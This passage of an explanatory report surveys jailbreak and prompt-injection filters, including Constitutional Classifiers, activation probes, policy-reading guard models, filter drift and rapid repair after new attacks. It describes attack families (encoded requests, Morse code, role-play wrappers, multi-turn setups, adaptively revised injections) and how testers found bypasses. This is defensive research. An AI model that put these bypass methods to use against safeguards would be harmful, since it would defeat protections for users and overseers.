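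5. **Set the thresholds.** They try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that catches the most attacks within set limits on wrongful blocks. One limit allows at most half a percentage point more refusals on longer WildChat conversations.
6. **Screen each conversation.** The prompt classifier gives its score before the answer begins. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold.

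For the last step to work, the answer classifier has to predict from the opening words whether the complete answer will be harmful, because if it waits too long, the user will already have read the dangerous part. Among about 10,000 answers to attacks, Sharma and colleagues found 117 that had already revealed harmful information when the classifier stopped them. During one test, a programming error in the surrounding software also let up to 128 more tokens through after a block, and the researchers at first mistook the result for a universal jailbreak.

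Training on harmless examples from the allowed categories improved the filter's resistance to attacks by more than 40%. These examples help because they let developers set a lower threshold for blocking. If a classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, its developers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, and more attacks then fall below it.

### Editing the constitution is rule maintenance

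A constitution is a list of rules that people write and revise, so a classifier trained on one still needs some of the work that EasyList's editors do. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the categories regularly as tests reveal weaknesses. In early experiments, they reduced wrongful blocks by adding allowed categories for subjects that the classifier had blocked too often, then retraining it.

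Adding a category of allowed content serves the same purpose as adding an exception rule but works less directly, because it only changes the training examples. The retrained classifier may still block some of that content, and it may classify unrelated content differently than before, so the developers have to retest the whole filter. But a one-line category such as "the chemistry of cooking" covers questions that a rule list would need thousands of text patterns to match.

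Anthropic went through this process with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 with a filter that blocked nearly all biology questions. When the filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts, updating the training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks then fell by about 85%. Users could get help with lab results and symptoms, while questions about virology and toxicology still went to the less capable model.

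No list of words could have made this change, because "virus" appears in questions about a child's cold as well as in weapons research.

### Which filter survived the testers?

The best-known results for the original Constitutional Classifiers come from three versions of the filter, and the version that people attacked for thousands of hours was not the one with the low refusal rate:

| Version | Test against attacks | Refusals on ordinary Claude traffic |
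|---|---|---|
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 active testers, for an estimated 4,720 hours | About 44% |
| Improved version for the same weapons | A sample of prompts the testers had already written | About 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons only | Automatically generated attacks | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |

Anthropic offered the testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 attempts they reported drew answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. That is a good result against motivated people, but the chatbot refused 44% of its users' requests, which would make it useless to most of them.

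The improved version blocked even more of the sampled prompts than the prototype did. However, people had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody had the chance to adapt them to the improved version. The test of the chemical-weapons version included some attack techniques that were not in its training. That version blocked more than 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. Those attacks also came from a fixed collection, so the test could not show what a persistent attacker would find.

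The 0.38% figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The rate also varies widely between users, so a chemist could find the filter intolerable while most other users never notice it. Among chemistry conversations from WildChat, the filters blocked an additional 3.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge needed to classify the questions correctly.

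Running both classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of the model they protected.

### A cheap first stage for an expensive judge

Cunningham and colleagues presented the successor in January 2026. It builds on their exchange classifier, a combined filter for prompts and answers. This filter needed no new kind of training, since they found that their existing prompt classifier could check both if it also received the answer.

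An attacker who uses the disguised requests and answers that this filter is meant to catch gets worse results, because the model has to work through the disguise while solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA's hardest questions, but two attacks of this kind cut that to 32% and 49%. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

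Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade to reduce the compute needed to check every answer in context. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. It passed on about 10% of traffic.

Any attack that the first stage misses gets through, as with a word list that chooses prompts for inspection. If the first stage caught 98% of attacks and the second caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 93%. To limit missed attacks, the researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests.

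The cascade system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold saving on its own, so dividing the work between two stages contributed less than a factor of two. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it had to read every exchange, so it accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. Any large further saving had to come from making the first stage more efficient.

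### Reading the guarded model's activations

A language model has already processed the conversation by the time a filter needs to judge it. At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations, which help to determine the next word. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers instead of reading the text again. Cunningham and colleagues give this formula for its basic form:

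pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

- pₜ is the estimated probability, after token t, that the exchange is harmful.
- ψₜ is the list of activations at token t. The researchers' main probe joins those from every layer into one list.
- W is a list of weights, one for each activation, which training adjusts. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
- b is a single number that training also adjusts.
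- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1.

If the weighted sum plus b is 0, the probability is 50%. A total of 3 gives about 95%, and a total of −3 gives about 5%.

Training such a probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, since half of the answers that begin with it are harmful. A filter that checks the answer as it appears would then rate harmless openings as possibly harmful.

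The researchers made two changes to training. They averaged the total over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not get an answer blocked. They also gave more weight to the positions with the highest averages. For averages z₁, z₂ and so on, the weight at position t is e^(zₜ) divided by the sum of e^z over all positions. With three positions averaging −4, −4 and 2, the last gets 99.5% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore has little effect on training. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly, which suits a filter that ends the answer at a single alarm.

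A probe requires very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe was also accurate. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information, none of whose attempts had been used as training data. Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

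Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers agreed more, so combining them helped less. The researchers chose the mixture that worked best on the test data, which inflates the combined scores, although a plain average did almost as well.

Unlike a separate classifier, a probe needs the activations of the model it protects, so a customer who receives only that model's text cannot add one. Training also fits the probe's weights to that model's activations, so a developer will probably need to train a new probe for each new model.

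### How much better is the final system?

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The researchers compared it with the earlier designs:

| System | Compute, with the separate filters as 100 | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
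|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest improvement. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and less than a twenty-eighth as much as the original pair of filters. If that pair added 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues estimated, the new system would add less than 1%.

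Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier work, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Much of the difference must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or training data. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the cascade. The researchers measured the 0.05% rate over a month of live traffic in "shadow" mode, in which the filter records its decisions without affecting users.

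The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. At the original filters' rate they would have found about four, so luck could explain part of the improvement. Across the three newer systems, testers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. This is stronger evidence that judging prompts and answers together helps.

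No one found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an undefended model. Testers in the same programme had also failed to find one against the two-stage cascade. But according to a footnote in the paper, outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, after substantial effort and with automated tools. So when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is a weak guarantee that none exists, including for the final system. It does show that breaking these filters takes more time and skill than most people have.

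### Models that read the policy every time

OpenAI has released a guard model that doesn't need retraining when its rules change. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model receives a written policy and an item to judge, then reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. For example, a gaming forum could give it a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could give it one on fake reviews. If the forum decided to allow discussion of old cheats, a moderator could add a sentence to the policy, and the model would apply the change in its next verdict.

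This is as quick as editing a blocklist, and the rule can describe a meaning instead of a word. The model can still misread the rule. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company gave several models multiple policies at once and counted a result as correct only if a model applied every policy correctly:

| Model | All policies applied correctly |
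|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the general model behind the larger version | 32.5% |

These scores understate how accurately the models judge each policy. A model that judged each of five unrelated policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. On a simpler public test of harmful content, both versions had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items that a filter catches, and is high only when both are high. On ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot, they scored 79% to 80%. None of these tests measures how often the model would block harmless conversations in ordinary traffic.

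Specialised training raised the larger version's score from 32.5% to 46.3%, so being able to read a policy is not enough on its own. Anthropic's earlier experiments support this. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions for acting as a filter, but a smaller model they trained on the constitution resisted attacks better, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run. Adding 32 worked examples to the instructions did not close the gap. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

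The model's written reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous sentence in the policy. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model received, so it is a less reliable explanation than the name of the blocklist entry that Azure reports after a match.

Reading a policy and reasoning about it is also slow. The larger version has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, and it fits on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller version uses 3.6 billion per token and responds faster. One chip might be enough for a forum, but a service with millions of users would need many.

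OpenAI also uses a cascade to reduce the computing power needed. As of October 2025, small classifiers picked out conversations about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then checked those against a detailed policy. OpenAI's first stage screened for topics, whereas Anthropic's screens for signs of harm. A topic filter is easier to build and harder to fool with polite wording, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the more computationally demanding second stage. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns more about the risks, which is faster than retraining a classifier.

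### What Anthropic's 2026 filters block

The filters on Claude Fable 5 cover far more than the weapons questions in the earlier tests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic has published the categories behind its cybersecurity classifiers:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
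| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its threshold so that the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier retrained in June 2026 stopped a newly reported bypass but also flagged more ordinary coding requests.

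At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not a false positive rate. Nor is it directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that the final Constitutional Classifiers system refused, though a higher figure is unsurprising given the filters' much broader coverage. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic did not publish the number before or after. Fallbacks do make each mistake less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic also keeps traffic for 30 days, partly to find wrongful blocks, which gives it evidence that EasyList's editors lack when visitors don't notice a broken page.

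Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's other safeguards from users. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said it did this because a visible filter has to be robust against people probing it, whereas a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic called hiding the safeguards the wrong choice and made the blocks visible within days of the launch.

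Even a filter that understood text better would misjudge some high-risk requests, because a security consultant and a criminal may ask for exactly the same program and differ only in whether the target's owner has given permission. Anthropic therefore also makes exceptions based on who the user is. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Fable version released in November 2026 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which uses the same underlying model.

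## How quickly does a trained filter go out of date?

A trained filter goes out of date slowly while attackers make small changes to old jailbreaks, but it can fail at once against a new kind of attack. The clearest measurement of the slow decline comes from Piet and colleagues, who trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data. Without retraining, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Weekly retraining prevented almost all of this increase, without anyone labelling the new prompts by hand. But even the retrained detector caught only a small fraction of the attacks produced by automated tools, because its training data contained nothing like them.

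### Ten months of jailbreaks

Researchers need dated prompts to measure how quickly a filter goes out of date, and AI companies seldom share their users' conversations. Piet and colleagues built a substitute from public sources. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. The researchers first checked WildChat's suspicious conversations by hand and found 54 jailbreaks.

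About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers didn't know how often people used each one, so they estimated it from the votes. They tracked 76 jailbreaks through 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten a day at random. For about half of the draws, the odds depended on a jailbreak's total votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known. For the rest, the odds depended on how fast the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest tricks. For example, if an old jailbreak has 300 votes and gains 1 a day, while a newer one has 100 and gains 9 a day, a simulated novice choosing between these two would pick the old one 75% of the time. A simulated experienced user would pick the newer one 90% of the time.

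The other 900 or so come from a collection of prompts that people had posted on sites such as Reddit and Discord. The collection's labels were unreliable, so the researchers relabelled it largely by hand. They also gave nearly every jailbreak in the dataset a different harmful request, so that a detector could not score well by memorising requests.

The dataset therefore reflects real changes in what was popular, but not actual use. It also contains each of the 76 jailbreaks from the voting site about 40 times on average, so a few new ones could account for much of the rise in misses. It excludes attacks that take several messages or work for only one request.

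### Retraining a filter on its own labels

Self-training means retraining a classifier on labels that it assigned itself. In this study it worked as follows:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developers train a classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels the next week's prompts.
3. The developers add those prompts to the training data, treat the labels as correct, and train a new version.
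4. The new version labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

A classifier retrained on its own labels can keep up with jailbreaks that change in small steps, although it can't learn from an attack that it labels harmless. Suppose a popular jailbreak contains ten phrases that the classifier associates with attacks. In March someone replaces three of them, and the classifier still recognises the prompt by the other seven. Retraining then teaches it the three new phrases. By June the jailbreak may contain none of the original ten, but the retrained classifier has learned their replacements.

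At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that the researchers never retrained missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole test, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Weekly self-training cut that to 0.3%, which on roughly 3,500 jailbreaks would be about 10 misses instead of 150. A detector retrained weekly on human labels, which people would have spent months producing, also missed 0.3%.

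However, self-training did this well only when the researchers started with a full month of human labels and retrained the whole of a fairly capable model, a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters. In other setups it helped little or did harm. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Setup | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
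|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting labels | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting labels | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| A model a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Retraining only a small final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

With one week of starting labels, or with only the final layer retrained, updating the detector made it worse than leaving it unchanged. Human labels fixed the problem in every case, so the new prompts were useful and the problem came from the detector's own labels for them. If a classifier makes too many mistakes at the start, later versions trained on its labels can learn those mistakes.

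The researchers also tried to save computing time by retraining the classifier on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. It then missed 2.2%, slightly more than with no retraining, presumably because those were the prompts it was most likely to label wrongly.

All these figures depend on the threshold keeping false positives at the chosen rate, but the actual rate can drift too, as *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports for malware detectors.

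### Slow change and attackers who do not adapt

Self-training relied on jailbreaks changing slowly and on attackers not adapting to the detector. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or write prompts to get past it. That was true of their data, since people in 2023 were trying to beat ChatGPT and researchers built the detector later. An attacker who targeted the detector would keep only the prompts that got through. Self-training would label those prompts harmless and teach the next version to let them through too.

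More recent traffic shows attacks still changing at a fairly steady pace. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines prompt injections, which are instructions that someone hides in a web page or other material to redirect an AI agent that reads it. The researchers collected injections from real websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026, and sorted 30,552 of them by method, position on the page and goal. They had found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. Injections that tried to give the agent a new role also grew from 21% of the total in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026.

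The 133 new combinations appeared among about 15,500 injections, which looks more like gradual change than a sudden break. But the collection probably understates how much was new, because it includes only pages that a classifier flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns, and so misses any injection that got past both. The researchers also didn't run an unchanged detector over the year, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a filter would have lost.

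Attacks change faster when an attacker adapts them. In the same work, Chen and colleagues tried injections from their collection on agents running seven different language models. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. A program then revised each failed injection using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total, and the success rates rose to between 31% and 95%. Those attacks targeted the agents and not a filter, but even a filter retrained every week would have the same problem if someone could make 64 attempts against it in an afternoon.

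### Testing what a jailbreak does

Piet and colleagues expected that a radically new jailbreak would eventually defeat self-training, so they also built a form of behavioural detection called active monitoring. This is the test described earlier, which tries a suspect prompt's exploit, or wrapper, on other harmful requests.

The researchers tested each wrapper with ten requests, each for a different kind of harm, and counted it as a jailbreak if the answers covered at least five kinds. Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful answers avoids a common mistake. Some long prompts are so specific that a model ignores the substituted request and gives the original answer all ten times. Those answers are all harmful but contain only one kind of harm, so the system correctly classifies the wrapper as not universal.

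Running ten extra requests for every prompt would cost too much, so the system tests only prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. An attack therefore normally has to succeed once before active monitoring can detect it, though developers could still use the monitoring to discover new attacks.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. But active monitoring did not get worse over the ten months. It also did much better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that search for text that makes a model comply. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. The self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

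Those two low figures are a better guide to a sudden change than the rise to 5.5%, because that rise came from people gradually varying a familiar style of prompt.

A 1% false positive rate is too high for active monitoring to run unsupervised on a large service. The researchers suggest giving the monitoring results to analysts, who could add confirmed attacks to the classifier's training data. Analysts could not read every false positive, but they could start with wrappers that appear repeatedly.

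### Why guard models do worse on new prompts

Developers often choose a guard model by its score on public test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young considers it the best at handling unfamiliar prompts.

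With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Chance could explain all of Granite Guardian's drop, but not a drop of 57 points.

The two sets also contained different shares of harmless prompts. According to the study's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard model that lets almost everything through will look much better on the public set for that reason alone. The last two columns below correct for this. They are estimates, and assume that each model did equally well on harmless prompts in both sets:

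| Guard model | Public prompts judged correctly | New prompts judged correctly | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the correction, but nearly all of Llama Guard's 26-point drop disappears, because Llama Guard caught few harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian's small drop is weak evidence that it is a good filter, because it caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misjudged a third of the harmless ones.

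The new prompts also differed in kind from most public ones, which ask openly for something harmful or use a well-known jailbreak. Many of the new ones present the request as business or research. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database. There is little reason to block this message when it is seen on its own, so some of the guard models' "misses" may be reasonable. Young acknowledges that prompts written for the study may favour styles that its author expected to succeed.

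Another possible explanation is that some guard models had trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. Young suspects this but could not prove it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* has more direct evidence from prompt injection. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark, at a false positive rate of 1%, but its published training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that imitates the records and messages an agent reads, it caught 2.1%.

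Memorised attacks were only part of the reason. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, but only as short, standalone prompts. When the researchers placed the 62 attacks inside the product data that a customer-service agent reads, PIGuard caught 52% of those it had been trained on and 56% of the others. It had apparently learned to recognise inputs of a certain form, and training on a particular attack did not help it catch that attack in another form. A filter could therefore lose much of its accuracy when the company that runs it connects it to a new kind of input, even if the attacks stay the same.

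Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* that classifiers work well on unfamiliar types of jailbreak. They removed one type at a time from a classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on that type. It missed none of the prompts that claimed a privileged mode and 4% of those that asked the model to play a character. It did worst on appeals to the model's ethics, the type least like the rest, missing 8% of them.

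People wrote these older jailbreaks by hand, and many share phrases across types. A separate program had sorted most of them into types with somewhat over 80% accuracy, so some prompts of the "removed" type probably stayed in the training data. Even so, the results fit with the other tests, where a classifier handles new jailbreaks well if they resemble old ones and misses more of them as the resemblance fades.

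### Recognising an unfamiliar prompt

Since a filter is least reliable on prompts unlike its training data, it would help if it could flag them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small guard model that does this. For each prompt, the model produces a list of numbers, f, that represents the text. The researchers then calculate how far f lies from the average list for known safe prompts, and separately from the average for known unsafe ones:

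d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

μ is the average list, and Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary, individually and together. With only one number, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations, so if the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a prompt with the value 16 has a distance of 3. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if it is too far from both averages.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types. The method flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, for an F1 score of 96.1%. However, more than half of the test prompts were attacks. The figures imply that the method also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, it would flag about 350,000 ordinary prompts a day out of 10 million.

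The guard model then learns from the flagged prompts one at a time. For each type of attack, the researchers held back 50 prompts and counted how many updates the model needed to reach its best score on them. It needed a median of 2, with a range of 2 to 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of 4. Attacks that encoded the request or translated it into Zulu took the longest to learn. After the updates, the model still had an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts.

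Learning a new attack from two examples is impressive, but the test was easier than real use would be. The researchers used only flagged prompts that really were attacks. In practice, unfamiliar prompts would include harmless ones, such as questions in a language the guard model had rarely seen, and someone would have to separate them from the attacks. The test also included no harmless prompts in the disguised forms, so a model that had learned to block everything in Zulu, making it useless to Zulu speakers, would have scored just as well.

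Newer systems automate more of this process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that monitors live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new categories of harm. When it finds a failure, a program generates matching pairs of harmful and harmless examples and retrains the filter on them. The harmless examples should make the filter less likely to block a whole language or format. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates its detector from outside reports of new jailbreaks and from its own experience. The paper found that each kind of update improved detection.

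### Knowing when retraining is due

A run of strange prompts suggests that attackers have found something new, though a single one may mean nothing. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for such runs. The test compares recent attack prompts with each known method of attack and raises an alarm only if none of them explains the prompts. A switch from one known method to another should not set it off.

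For each known method k, the researchers keep a set of nₖ example prompts. They measure how far a new prompt x lies from what is typical of that method, then count how many of the examples lie at least as far away:

pₖ(x) = (1 + number of examples at least as far away as x) / (nₖ + 1)

A small pₖ(x) means x would be unusual for that method. If 4 of 99 examples are at least as far away, pₖ(x) is 5/100, or 0.05. The test measures the evidence against the method as −log pₖ(x), which is about 3.0 here. The average is about 1 for prompts that do come from the method.

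The test then averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and takes the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. It raises an alarm if this average exceeds a threshold three times in a row. Defenders can then send later prompts to a stricter review while they investigate.

Qian and colleagues tried this on simulated sequences of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to an unknown method halfway through. The test detected the switch in 45.8% of them. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole sequence detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 sequences that used one known method throughout. Most of the missed switches were to methods that closely resembled a known one. An existing filter is more likely to catch those attacks without retraining, so these misses are less worrying.

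The researchers also added each version to Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, and replayed recorded attacks. Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the ten-prompt version raised this to 37.4%, and adding the other version raised it to 40.0%, assuming that the stricter review prevents the harmful answer.

The main obstacle to using this test in service is that every prompt in these sequences was an attack. Harmless prompts don't fit any known method of attack either, so ordinary traffic would probably set off the alarm constantly. A company would first have to separate out the attacks, and if it used its existing filter to do that, it would lose the new attacks that the filter misses. Active monitoring might be a better source of prompts, because it identifies attacks by their effect and so would catch some that the filter let through.

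## After a new attack is seen, is a rule or a classifier the better repair?

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can write a rule that matches it or train a classifier to recognise it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested both repairs on the same attacks. Given one example of an attack, both stopped most repeats of it. The rules were much less effective against altered versions, while the retrained classifier still worked fairly well. The classifier is therefore the better repair in most cases, although a rule can be in place sooner and suits a few kinds of attack.

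Peng and colleagues suggested that developers prepare to repair filters quickly. They did not expect anyone to build a filter that stops every jailbreak, since people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

### Six kinds of attack and five repairs

The researchers' benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six families of attack. Attacks in one family encode the harmful request, and those in another lead up to it over several messages. The researchers applied each family to 100 harmful requests to produce attacks that a filter could learn from, and to 100 different requests to test the repaired filter. They then applied an altered version of each family to a third set of 100. The encoding family, for example, used letter substitution or numerical codes in the first two sets and Morse code in the third.

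The attacks targeted three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models from Meta and Mistral. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts for all three. The researchers tried five ways of repairing this system after it had let an attack through:

- **Regular expressions.** A language model writes text patterns, and the filter blocks any prompt that matches one of them.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training adjusts Llama Guard 2, using the new attacks and harmless prompts.
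- **A small separate classifier.** Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learns which lists belong to attacks.
- **Worked examples.** Llama Guard 2 receives the five known attacks that most resemble the prompt, with no retraining.
- **A reminder.** The system adds a sentence to the user's prompt that tells the protected model to consider the request carefully.

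### Turning one example into a thousand

One jailbreak is very little training data for a filter. Suppose the jailbreak hides a question about picking locks inside a film script. A filter trained on that prompt alone might learn to block questions about locks, or film scripts, or just that exact wording.

To avoid this, Peng and colleagues used a method they call jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model describes the strategy of the observed jailbreak and then applies it to other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each family. In the lock example, the copies would keep the film script and change the request, so the filter could learn what the attacks have in common. They also included harmless prompts from WildChat so the filter could learn what not to block.

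Many of the copies were failures. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but came out as a question about how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. The training sets contained about 1,000 copies per family, so the researchers evidently kept failures like this one and labelled them as attacks.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rules, taking one attack at a time and proposing a pattern for it. A program checked that the pattern was valid, ran quickly, matched the attack and matched none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If the pattern failed, the program sent the model the reason, and the model had up to five tries. The researchers repeated this for every observed jailbreak and every copy, which could produce thousands of patterns.

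With so many patterns, even very rare mistakes can add up. If each of 5,000 patterns matched 1 harmless prompt in 100,000, any one of them would probably pass a check against 6,000 harmless prompts, but together they could block up to 5% of harmless traffic. The true figure would be lower, because patterns written for similar copies would match many of the same harmless prompts.

The researchers fine-tuned the guard model on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then set its threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before. Without this step, a stricter threshold could have stopped more attacks even if the guard model had learned nothing.

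### Altered attacks show the difference

After one example per attack family, the regular expressions cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold, on average across the three models, and fine-tuning cut it more than 240-fold. On the altered attacks, fine-tuning still cut the success rate more than 15-fold, while the regular expressions lost much more of their effectiveness. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that succeeded before the repair, about 4 original and 64 altered ones would still succeed after fine-tuning.

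A pattern written for numerical codes, for example, does not match Morse code. The small separate classifier also did much worse on altered attacks, so training on examples alone was not enough. It learned only from the numbers that another small model had assigned to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 already had extensive training in language and in harmful requests, which probably helped it recognise an attack in a new form.

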